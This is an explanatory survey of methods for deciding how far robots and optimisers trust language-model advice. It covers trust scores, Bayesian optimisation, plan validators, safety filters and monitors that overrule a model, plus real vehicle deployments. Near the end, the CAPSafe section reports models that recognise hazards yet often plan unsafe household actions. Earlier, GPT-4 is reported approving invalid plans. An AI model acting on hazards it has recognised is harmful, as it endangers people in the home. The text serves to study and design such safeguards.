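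Running an open model on the robot's own computer gives access to all the probabilities, and to the internal values that CURE uses. It also prevents a provider from invalidating the threshold by changing the model without notice. After such a change, the designer would have to label new calibration examples, because the new model would write different options. Labeling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

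## Optimisers that learn from results how far to follow the model

KnowNo's threshold stays fixed once the designer sets it, even if the language model later gets better or worse. A system can instead adjust how much it relies on the model as results come in, provided it can measure how useful each piece of advice was. This approach suits choosing scientific experiments, because every experiment produces a number that the system can compare with the advice.

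Suppose chemists want the mixture of ten ingredients that produces hydrogen fastest, and they can run about a hundred trials. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. A program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to those results, and the model gives every untried mixture a predicted output and an uncertainty. A formula combines the two, much as UCT does in tree search, to select a mixture with a high predicted output or high uncertainty. After each trial, the program refits the model and repeats the process. The program has no built-in knowledge of chemistry, so its early trials are largely guesses, and a language model may be able to suggest better ones.

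### BORA asks when the search stalls

*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) runs an ordinary optimiser alone until a set number of consecutive steps have each improved the best result by less than 5%. The next step depends on how the optimiser's average uncertainty compares with the highest it has recorded. Above 50% of that level, the language model (GPT-4o-mini, now several generations old) proposes new trials. Between 30% and 50%, it picks two of five candidates that the optimiser suggests. Below 30%, the optimiser continues alone.

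BORA then scores the advice. A trial that sets a new record earns 1. Otherwise:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(shortfall from the record ÷ record))

BORA's trust in the model is the average of the last three scores, starting from a score of 0.9. BORA lengthens the wait before its next query to the model when trust falls and shortens it when trust rises. With ten ingredients, the initial wait is seven stalled steps. The table shows what happens if the model's first three interventions all lead to mixtures that produce nothing.

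| Interventions so far | Latest score | Trust | Stalled steps before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 18 |

A fourth failure would not change the trust or the wait. Useless advice still scores 0.27 here, and a near miss scores just under 0.5, so if the language model gives bad advice, BORA queries it less often but never stops entirely.

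Cissé and colleagues ran BORA and six other methods ten times on each of six tasks, with up to 105 trials per run. On the hydrogen task, BORA's cumulative regret (the total shortfall from the best possible result) was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, which starts from an expert's guess and never revises it. BORA beat ColaBO on five of the six tasks, which could be chance (p = 0.20). Its advantage over HypBO, which also uses fixed expert guesses, was statistically significant (p = 0.02). GPT-4o-mini supplied the "expert" guesses in most of these tests, so the results are little evidence of how BORA would compare with methods that use human experts' guesses.

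Samani and Atkeson report that BORA's best values were up to 67% higher than those of an optimiser that relied on the model alone. These comparisons support combining the model with Bayesian optimisation, but they don't show how much the trust score contributes. Measuring that would require comparing BORA with a version that consults the model after a fixed number of stalled steps.

### CALIPER tests the model's predictions against measurements

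*CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) searches for molecules that do well on two properties at once, such as solubility and drug-likeness. Before the search, it prompts the language model Qwen3.6-Flash in three expert roles. Each role returns a prediction of both properties for every candidate, with a stated confidence. CALIPER combines these predictions into a prior and fits a Gaussian process to the differences between the prior and the measurements. Each role has a separate weight for each property, which increases when the role's predictions of that property prove accurate.

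As measurements come in, CALIPER also calculates how well each of three options would have explained the results so far: the prior weighted by stated confidence, the prior without that weighting, and no prior. It then divides the weight among them accordingly.

The published formula shifts this weight gradually. Suppose that after 16 measurements, having no prior explains each result about 2.7 times better, on average, than either version of the prior. A standard Bayesian comparison would multiply those factors, giving odds of nearly nine million to one against the prior. CALIPER uses the average per measurement and always reserves some weight for the prior, so "no prior" gets only about half the weight. A separate control can shrink the prior further when all the roles have predicted badly.

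The table shows the hypervolume, which here is the area covered by the best trade-offs found between the two properties. A molecule with a perfect score on both would give a hypervolume of 1.

| Dataset | No prior | Prior always used | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 0.7161 | 0.7256 | 0.7254 |
| FreeSolv (attraction to water) | 0.6218 | 0.5743 | 0.6218 |
| Lipophilicity (affinity for fats) | 0.9291 | 0.9282 | 0.9309 |

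Each figure averages five runs, and only the FreeSolv difference is larger than the standard errors. On FreeSolv, the optimiser without a prior already found the best available set of molecules in every run, so CALIPER could not improve on it, but it did no worse.

CALIPER was less successful in a larger lipophilicity test with 300 candidates. The hypervolume was 0.9452 with no prior, 0.9390 with the prior always in use and 0.9398 with CALIPER, so CALIPER recovered only about an eighth of the loss from always using the prior. Qwen3.6-Flash, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all underestimated the lipophilicity score, and reweighting them can't remove an error they share. Stated confidence didn't help on ESOL, where it tended to be higher when the error was larger.

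### LABO pays for an experiment when the prediction is doubtful

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, use a language model's predictions as a cheap substitute for some experiments. They assume that the two are related as follows:

real result = ρ × model's prediction + discrepancy

LABO estimates ρ from the candidates for which it has both a prediction and a measurement. It fits one Gaussian process to the predictions and another to the discrepancies, and uses their variances to decide whether a new candidate needs an experiment:

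discrepancy share = variance of the discrepancy ÷ (variance of the discrepancy + ρ² × variance of the prediction)

If the share is above 0.75, LABO runs the experiment. Otherwise, it adds the model's prediction to its data. A model that always predicts ten units too high does little damage, because LABO can learn the discrepancy and subtract it. However, the rule does not account for total uncertainty. Variances of 8 and 2 trigger an experiment, and so do variances of 0.08 and 0.02, even though LABO's estimate of the second result is already quite precise.

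Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested LABO on six tasks, which ranged from separating xenon and krypton to composing a healthy sandwich. They report that on all six it beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation and three other methods that use language models, given the same number of real evaluations. When they replaced the language model's predictions with random numbers on the gas-separation task, LABO improved more slowly and ended with a worse result, so the predictions did contain useful information.

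They also varied the threshold. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Threshold | Gas separation: best result | Steps to reach 90% of best | Predictions per experiment | Fullerene: best result | Predictions per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10.78 | 24.6 | 1.5 | 0.9490 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 11.23 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 0.9512 | 3.9 |
| 0.85 | 11.17 | 12.6 | 5.3 | 0.9499 | 14.6 |

Relying more on the model made the gas-separation search faster, and the final results hardly differ between settings of 0.75 and 0.85. The main comparison used 0.75, which was the best of six settings on these two tasks. Because the comparison includes the same two tasks, it may slightly overstate LABO's performance.

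### Counting right and wrong answers

A household robot often gets a simpler result than a measurement, such as whether the toaster was in the room the model named. The simplest way to learn from such results is to count them. The robot starts with a = 1 for correct answers and b = 1 for incorrect ones, then adds 1 to the matching count after each answer. The counts define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible reliability r is:

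plausibility of r = r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1), rescaled so that the total is 1

estimated reliability = a ÷ (a + b)

In the earlier example of a search log, the model's top-ranked room was correct for 16 of 20 objects. The counts become 17 and 5, and the estimate is 17/22, or 77%. With only 20 answers, the estimate is still uncertain, and the distribution puts 95% of the probability between about 58% and 92%. A designer could use the middle of that range for choosing a cupboard and the bottom for decisions where mistakes are serious.

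The starting counts keep the optimiser from fully trusting the model after a few lucky answers. After three correct answers and no errors, the estimate is 80%, not 100%. If the designer has tested the model on similar questions before, those results can replace the starting counts.

### Forgetting old results

Plain counts respond slowly when the model changes. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 160 right, and then the provider replaces it with one that is right only 40% of the time. The old results outnumber the new ones until the new model has answered 200 questions.

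A discounted count multiplies the accumulated results by a factor, such as 0.95, before adding each new one. Older results therefore count for less, and with a factor of 0.95 the total never exceeds the equivalent of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 answers. In the table, the new model's correct answers are assumed to arrive at an even rate, and the starting counts are not discounted.

| Answers since the replacement | Estimate from plain counts | Estimate with a factor of 0.95 |
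|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 77% |
| 20 | 76% | 54% |
| 60 | 71% | 43% |
| 200 | 60% | 41% |

Discounting makes the estimate noisier. Even if the model never changed, the estimate would typically vary by about six percentage points either way. If the designer knows when the model was replaced, it is better to restart the counts at that point and use the discount for unannounced changes.

BORA stops using older results abruptly, since its trust in the model depends on only three scores. CALIPER discounts each role's record by 1.5% per measurement, so over a search of 16 measurements the earliest results keep nearly 80% of their influence.

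### Hedge reweights several sources

A robot may have several sources of advice, such as two language models and a log of where this family has left things. The Hedge rule gives every source a weight and lowers it according to the source's errors:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss), then divide all the weights by their sum

The loss runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst, and η sets how fast the weights change. In this invented example, η is 0.5, a wrong room has a loss of 1, and the three sources start with equal weights.

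| Source | Wrong rooms in ten searches | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 2 | 63% |
| Household log | 4 | 23% |
| Language model B | 5 | 14% |

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use fallible predictions, gives the standard guarantee. With M sources and T rounds, the average loss under these weights, summed over all rounds, exceeds the best single source's total by at most a constant times √(T × ln M). With the usual constant and a well-chosen η, the bound is about seven extra wrong rooms in 100 searches with three sources.

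The guarantee compares Hedge only with the best available source, so it means little if all the sources are bad. It applies only to the loss the designer chose. Here a wrong room adds a loss of 1 whether it is next door or at the far end of the house, so the robot can pick few wrong rooms and still walk a long way. Hedge also needs the loss of every source in every round, including those the robot didn't follow. A successful search provides these losses, as it does for offline replay.

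CALIPER uses Hedge for a narrower choice, between two copies of the roles' records. One copy takes stated confidence into account and the other doesn't, and Hedge shifts weight towards the copy that predicts new measurements better.

### How the results can mislead

All these updates assume that the results fairly represent the advice. They may not, partly because a system sees results only for advice it followed or checked. Suppose a robot starts its counts of right and wrong answers at 1 each, and stops asking the model once its estimate of the model's accuracy falls below 50%. Even if the model is right 80% of the time, there is a one-in-four chance that its errors will at some point outnumber its correct answers. The robot would then drop a good model and never collect the evidence that would restore it.

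The random checks that Samani and Atkeson recommend prevent this if the robot corrects for how often it checks each kind of answer. To do so, it counts each checked answer as 1 ÷ (its probability of being checked) answers. Suppose a robot checks all 100 of its doubtful answers and finds 50 correct, then checks a random tenth of its 900 confident answers and finds 81 of those 90 correct. The raw accuracy is 131/190, or 69%, while the corrected accuracy is (50 + 81 × 10) ÷ 1,000, or 86%. The correction works only if every kind of answer has some chance of being checked. If that chance is very small, the estimate is noisy because each result represents many unchecked answers.

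An optimiser can also misjudge a model by applying evidence from one situation to another. BORA consults its model only during stalls, so its record of the model's advice covers only difficult stages of a search. As the best result so far approaches the maximum, even excellent advice can rarely improve on that result, so trust in the model falls even though the model has not become worse.

In a home, the model might be right about 18 of 20 kitchen items but only 4 of 10 tools. The combined count gives 72%, which is too low for the kitchen and far too high for the tools. Separate counts give 86% and 42%, but each is based on less evidence. Samani and Atkeson advise collecting results in the situations where the system will make its decisions, and recording what else changes when a system moves. For example, when one group moved a 3D-printing system to a new printer, the documentation given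 to its language models also changed, so either change could have caused a difference in results.

The last problem is working out whether the model caused a failure. If the model correctly predicts that the jug is in the fridge, but the fridge door sticks or the camera misses the jug, a robot that records only that the task failed will count a correct answer as an error. In SayCan's real-kitchen tests, judging the language model by completed tasks instead of correct plans would have understated its planning success rate by 21 percentage points.

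The remedy is to add to the search log what each later component did with the model's answer. If the object's true location remains unknown, the robot can divide the blame. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the camera misses a visible object 10% of the time. After a failed look, the probability that the model was right is:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 29%

The robot can add 0.29 to the correct count and 0.71 to the incorrect one, then replace these fractions with a whole point if it finds the object later.

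### A guarantee for advice of unknown quality

A new robot has no record of its model's answers, and an old record can be wrong. Another approach is to limit the damage in advance, however bad the model's advice is. The measure of performance is the robot's cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future, so a lower ratio is better. Consistency is the largest this ratio can be when the advice is right, and robustness is the largest it can be when the advice may be arbitrarily wrong.

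Suppose a robot finds a corridor blocked and can either wait or take a detour that adds 10 minutes. Without advice, the best fixed rule is to wait 10 minutes and then take the detour. This rule never delays the robot by more than twice the minimum. The choice is an example of the ski-rental problem, in which a skier rents by the day or buys skis without knowing how long the season will last.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues describe a rule that also uses a model's prediction. The designer chooses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust in the prediction. If the model predicts a blockage of at least 10 minutes, the robot waits 10 × λ minutes before taking the detour. Otherwise, it waits up to 10 ÷ λ minutes. With λ = 0.5, these waits are 5 and 20 minutes.

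| Prediction | Blockage lasts | What the robot does | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 minutes | Waits 5, then detours | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Long | Just over 5 minutes | Waits 5, then detours | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Short | 8 minutes | Waits 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Short | 30 minutes | Waits 20, then detours | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| None | 30 minutes | Waits 10, then detours | 20 | 10 | 2 |

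The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the minimum if the advice is right and 3 times if it is wrong. In general, these bounds are 1 + λ (the consistency) and 1 + 1/λ (the robustness), so setting λ to 0.2 would lower the first to 1.2 but raise the second to 6.

An estimate of reliability can help choose λ. If the advice is right with probability r, the average ratio is at most r × (1 + λ) + (1 − r) × (1 + 1/λ). This limit is lowest when λ = √((1 − r) ÷ r). For a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives λ = 0.5 and a limit of 1.8, slightly better than the ratio of 2 without advice. At 50% or below, the robot should ignore the model. The 58% to 92% range from the 20 searches would put λ between 0.85 and 0.29. Zhao, Tang and colleagues note that adjusting trust during a problem needs its own proof, so the robot has to fix λ before each blockage.

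### Advice that is almost right

Consistency describes performance only when the advice is correct, so a small error can worsen the result far more than its size suggests. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) shows this for a search along a line. Suppose a robot in a very long corridor doesn't know whether its charger is to the left or the right. If it goes back and forth, doubling the distance each time, it travels at most 9 times the direct distance to the charger. One version of this rule uses a predicted location to set the turning points. The robot then travels at most 3 times the direct distance if the prediction is exact, and at most 9 times if it is wrong.

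But the robot turns around exactly at the predicted spot. If the charger is just beyond it, the robot goes back and searches the other side first, and the ratio rises to almost 9. Benomar and Perchet call such a rule brittle. They lengthen the predicted distance by a random amount, so that the robot usually overshoots. With a moderate setting, the average ratio is at most 4 when the prediction is exact and at most 5.2 when the charger is 5% farther away than predicted. The worst case is still 9.

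In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) propose handling a long series of decisions by following the advice with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise doing what a standard algorithm would do. For three standard problems, they prove limits that hold over every stretch of the series. A separate monitor can therefore lower the probability when the model gets worse, with a known limit before and after the change. Their analysis assumes that each piece of advice is good or bad independently at random, which doesn't fit a model that repeats one mistake.

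### Why most robot planning falls outside these guarantees

Unlike in most household tasks, in the corridor problem the possible losses are known, the robot makes only one decision, and a rule that uses no advice already has a proven limit on its loss. If the detour might also be blocked, or the robot might knock something over, the factor of 3 no longer holds. Choosing at random between the model's plan and a safe one doesn't create a limit either. Zhao, Tang and colleagues show that if the loss from following bad advice is unlimited, so is the loss from any mixture that sometimes follows it.

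A guarantee also needs a precise definition of what the advice predicts and how to measure its error, which is available for a number of minutes but not for a paragraph about how to tidy a kitchen. Zhao, Tang and colleagues conclude that free-form output from a language model has no such guarantee without a new mathematical model and proof. Most existing proofs also leave out the resources used to obtain the prediction, such as the long time C-TRAIL spends waiting for the model's replies. A guarantee for one component doesn't automatically cover the whole robot either, because switching plans may take time or be impossible once the robot has moved things.

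A designer can still use these results for a small part of a task by restricting the question. If the model is asked only whether the corridor will stay blocked for more than 10 minutes, and can answer only yes or no, the corridor rule applies however the model reached its answer.

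## Blocksworld plans and the checks that can overrule a model

The corridor rule limits the damage that bad advice can do without deciding whether the advice is good. For some plans, a program can work out that the plan will fail, so the system can reject it before the robot moves. Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which a robot arm rearranges blocks into a required set of stacks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the rules. The arm holds one block at a time, lifts a block only if its hand is empty and nothing sits on the block, and stacks a block only on another that has nothing on top.

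### How a validator checks a plan

A validator is a program, independent of the language model, that checks a plan against explicit rules. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads each action, checks its requirements against the current state, and checks at the end that the goal holds. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. This plan passes:

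| Action | What the rules require | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | Hand empty, nothing on C | Arm holds C, nothing on A |
| Put C on the table | Arm holds C | Hand empty |
| Pick up A | Hand empty, nothing on A | Arm holds A |
| Stack A on B | Arm holds A, nothing on B | A is on B |

A model that fails to account for C might start by picking up A. The validator rejects that plan at the first action because C is still on top of A. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), 58.3% of the models' invalid plans broke a rule with their first action.

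### GPT-4 as planner and as judge

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 is now many generations old, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the experiment clearly shows how much depends on the check. GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 problems. A validator called VAL then reported the first error in each invalid plan and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times, which raised the total to 88. For the other 12 problems, a robot using the validator would have carried out no plan rather than an invalid one.

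When GPT-4 checked its own plans instead, only 55 of the final plans were valid. VAL's results for those plans show how reliable GPT-4's approval was.

| GPT-4's verdict | Valid plans | Invalid plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| Rejected | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, 41% were invalid, compared with 45% of all 100 final plans. Its approval would therefore have given a robot almost no information about whether a plan was valid.

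The table probably makes GPT-4 look worse at judging a single plan than it was. The loop ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the table leaves out the invalid plans it rejected earlier. With an average of 3.48 attempts per problem, GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans and rejected 248 before the final ones. If all of those were invalid, it accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. But the chance of accepting at least one invalid plan grows as the loop produces more of them. If the errors are independent, a judge that accepts 13% of invalid plans will accept at least one out of five about half the time.

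The accuracy of the feedback mattered more than its detail. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems (74%) when it was told only whether its plan was valid, and 43 (86%) when it was also told the first error. That difference could be due to chance. Both results are far above the 40% it solved with one attempt.

### Newer models plan and check much better

In the 2025 comparison by Goebel and Zips, a classical planner solved 91 of the 93 problems, far more than any language model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp have since tested newer models on 360 new, harder problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

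Language models' plans still need a validator, even though these results overturn the old claim that the models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, and in a logistics task called Rovers it solved 16 of 45 while a classical planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL and discarded any that failed. They note that the classical planners solve some of the tasks in seconds on one processor, while the models need large clusters of graphics chips.

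Models have also become better judges. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3% by having it criticise and revise its own plans, with five votes on each verdict. Feedback from a real validator gave 91.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the gain came from instructions to look up each action's requirements, check them and write out the resulting state, as a validator does. On slightly larger problems, this procedure raised success from 56% to 80%, while asking the model only to think the plan through raised it from 56.1% to 57.5%.

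Two methods with similar success rates can still differ in risk. When revision with a validator fails, the validator has flagged the plan as invalid. Bohnet and colleagues found that the most frequent error with self-critique was approving an invalid plan, which a robot would then carry out. The success rates were also further apart on the larger problems, at 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with the validator.

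### Three places to put an independent check

A validator suits a plan the system can examine in full before acting. Samani and Atkeson describe two other mechanisms, which work while the machine is moving. All three act on whatever the model produces, so they don't need an estimate of its reliability, but each needs its own information about the world.

| Check | What it does | What it must know |
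|---|---|---|
| Validator | Rejects a bad plan before execution | The requirements and effects of every action, the starting state and the goal |
| Safety filter | Changes or blocks a dangerous command | How the machine moves, how uncertain that movement is and where the obstacles are |
| Monitor with a fallback | Hands control to another controller near a limit | What the limit is, how fast the machine is approaching it and how long the fallback needs |

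In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for small wheeled robots that GPT-4o steers. GPT-4o receives the robot's position and distance readings and proposes speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. The filter then computes the reachable set, a region that contains every position the robot could reach with those commands, allowing for noise.

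In a simplified example, a robot drives straight at a wall 1 m away at 0.3 m/s for three one-second steps and then stops. Its starting position is uncertain by 2 cm either way and each step adds 3 cm, so it ends in a region between 0.79 m and 1.01 m from its start. The expected position of 0.9 m is safe, but the region includes the wall, so the filter has to change the plan. Slowing the last step to 0.2 m/s moves the region to between 0.69 m and 0.91 m, clear of the wall.

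The real filter adjusts the commands step by step to move the region away from obstacles. If it can't find a safe version in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. Every safe plan ends with a stop, so the robot always has a safe fallback. The filter can therefore stop the robot, which GPT-4o can't do because the researchers' prompt set a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s to prevent answers of zero.

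The simulated robot had no collisions in tests with three or five obstacles, and each run of the analysis took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds. Hafez and colleagues also prove that the robot stays safe if the obstacles don't move, the robot senses all of them immediately, the noise stays within known bounds, and the robot can brake to a stop and stay there. The first condition fails in a hallway where a child is running. The proof covers only collisions, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal.

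A monitor lets the language model's plan continue until the machine nears a limit, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how near. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If detecting the danger and handing over control take half a second, the car covers another 10 m, so the monitor has to act at least 35 m before a stationary obstacle. If it acts at 30 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though both the monitor and the brakes worked. The fallback must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. A small robot can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

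### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time and sometimes reject good plans. Samani and Atkeson use GPT-4's verdicts in the Blocksworld study to show the comparison. A check is worthwhile if:

invalid plans stopped × saving from each > number of checks × cost of a check + valid plans rejected × cost of each

In 100 checks, GPT-4 stopped seven invalid plans and wrongly rejected one valid plan. If stopping an invalid plan saves the robot 60 seconds, a check takes 2 seconds and a wrong rejection wastes 20, the checks save 7 × 60 = 420 seconds and use 220, so they are worth running. If each check took more than 4 seconds, checking would use more time than it saved. A validator that took a hundredth of a second per check would save 45 × 60 = 2,700 seconds and use one second in total.

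A check can pass this test and still be inadequate. If each invalid plan would cause an hour's worth of damage, a few minutes of checking with GPT-4 would save seven hours, but the robot would still carry out 38 damaging plans.

### Combining a cheap check with a costly one

Often the reliable check is a person or a slow simulation, which is too expensive to use every time. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, use a cheap check to decide when to pay for the costly one. The cheap check gives each answer a score w, which, if well calibrated, is the probability that the answer is correct. The system then picks the cheapest of three actions:

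cost of accepting = (1 − w) × cost of a wrong acceptance

cost of rejecting = w × cost of a wrong rejection

cost of asking = cost of the reliable check

In this invented example, the reliable check costs 1, a wrong acceptance 10 and a wrong rejection 4.

| Score | Accept | Reject | Ask | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

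The system accepts an answer if the first check gives it a probability of being correct above 0.9, rejects it if the probability is below 0.25, and pays for the reliable check in between. A well-calibrated first check therefore doesn't necessarily save money. If it gave every answer 0.6 and 60% of the answers were correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the system would still pay for the reliable check every time.

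Kiyani and colleagues' method adjusts its two thresholds whenever the reliable check reveals a mistake, because real scores may be badly calibrated. It also audits a random share of the confident decisions, as Samani and Atkeson recommend.

The method comes with a proof that both error rates stay near chosen targets, however inaccurate the initial check is. The bound is loose until the system has seen many answers. If the system audits one in ten confident decisions and uses one of the update rates from the experiments, the bound allows the rate of wrong acceptances to exceed its target by 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and by 3 points after 100,000. The measured rates were much closer to their targets, ending between 4.3% and 5.4% in the tests with a 5% target.

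In one test on small Sudoku puzzles, GPT-4o mini proposed each digit, DeepSeek-Chat scored it, and a program with the solution served as the reliable check.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both checks, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both checks, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Reliable check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

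The combination nearly matched constant checking with 46% fewer reliable checks. The reduction was smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the low-compute scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. There, 2 reliable checks per problem solved 60% of the problems, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. Even with a perfect check, the model solved fewer than half the Sudoku puzzles, because it still had to find the good moves itself after the check rejected bad ones.

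The error rates are averages over all decisions, and the thresholds depend only on the score. A household robot could therefore meet its overall target while accepting far too many bad plans that involve the stove. KnowNo's guarantee can likewise hold overall despite failures on a rare type of instruction.

### What a correct check can miss

A validator can apply its rules correctly and still approve a harmful plan. If the rule for using the microwave requires only an open door and a bowl in the gripper, a plan to heat a metal bowl is valid. The goal can be incomplete too, as in Bachner and Gamliel's beer task, where plans that left the fridge door open were valid.

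The rules also describe what each action is supposed to do, which may not be what happens. SayCan's robot failed at most of its drawer requests although all its plans were correct. A validator would have approved every plan because, under its rules, opening a drawer always leaves it open. Safety filters also depend on a description of the machine. Hafez and colleagues derived their description from 600 steps of driving in an empty environment, and a heavy load or a wet floor could make the robot slide farther than expected from those data.

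Perception errors can give a validator the wrong starting state. If a plan depends on ten facts about the scene and the camera gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, all ten will be correct only 82% of the time. Checking the state again after each action would catch some of these errors, but not an object that the camera keeps missing.

### When a language model writes the rules

Writing rules for a whole home is slow work. If a language model writes them, the validator depends on the source it is supposed to check, and it can apply a wrong rule without detecting the error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that planning descriptions written by language models usually have valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of them had the right meaning on Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024. Newer models may do better.

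Suppose 10% of a model's microwave plans fail to account for the danger of metal. If somebody else writes the rules for checking the plans and independently forgets metal 10% of the time, about 1% of the plans will be dangerous and still pass. If the model writes both and the same gap in its knowledge causes both omissions, the figure could be close to 10%, and the check would catch almost none of the dangerous plans.

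Even a formal check depends on how well the language model translates the plan. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated plans into a formal model, and a program called a model checker judged each translation valid, invalid or unknown. The paper warns that counting unknown verdicts as valid can make such a system look more reliable than it is. A robot should treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

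A model can still write a first draft of the rules. The same rules apply to thousands of plans, so a person can review them carefully once, which would be impossible to do for every plan. The designer can also run the validator on known dangerous plans, such as heating the metal bowl, and add a rule for each one the validator approves.

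## What happens when robots and vehicles act on wrong answers

Driverless taxis already carry passengers with help from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images. How much harm a wrong answer can cause depends first on what the vehicle or robot uses the answer for.

### Where language models influence real vehicles

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a model, trained with Google's Gemini, that gives the driving software "hints" about unusual scenes, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash site. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space, so faster software that combines camera, lidar and radar data does the driving. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

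Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle, where the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even though the lanes around the fire are clear. A false hint of this kind usually causes only a detour. Misreading a hand signal is riskier because the car could drive forward when an officer meant it to stop. The validation layer may accept that path if it is clear and legal. It also uses AI, so it could share some errors with the software it checks. Neither post states how often the hints are wrong or how strongly they affect the car's choice.

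Waymo reports that over 170 million miles without a human driver, to December 2025, its vehicles had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These figures describe the whole vehicle, so they don't show whether the hints prevent or contribute to crashes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, is cautious about relying on a single model. He said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate".

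The chip maker NVIDIA offers other manufacturers a family of driving models called Alpamayo, which NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes as a basis for building robotaxis. The models take in video and produce a path and a written explanation of it. Press reports differ on whether the models run in the car. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* says developers are meant to use them to train smaller models for the vehicle. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed Alpamayo as part of the full driving system, alongside a safety evaluator and conventional driving software. Both accounts could be true if the car runs a smaller version.

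There is less public evidence about household robots. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a video by the companies Figure and OpenAI in which a robot hands over an apple when someone asks for something to eat, then explains its choice. A demonstration like this shows what a robot can do, but not how often it fails.

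### Recognising a danger and still acting unsafely

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simulated homes described in text. Each model first judged whether single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, were safe. It then planned 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with an average of 12 potential hazards. A program carried out the plans step by step and recorded any hazard.

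| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Completed tasks | Completed safely | Completed safely, with safety help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 93.4% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 83.1% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 30.6% |

The third and fourth columns come from plans made without safety instructions. For the last column, Farag and colleagues added written guidelines and examples of safe plans, and had the model review its plan before the program carried it out.

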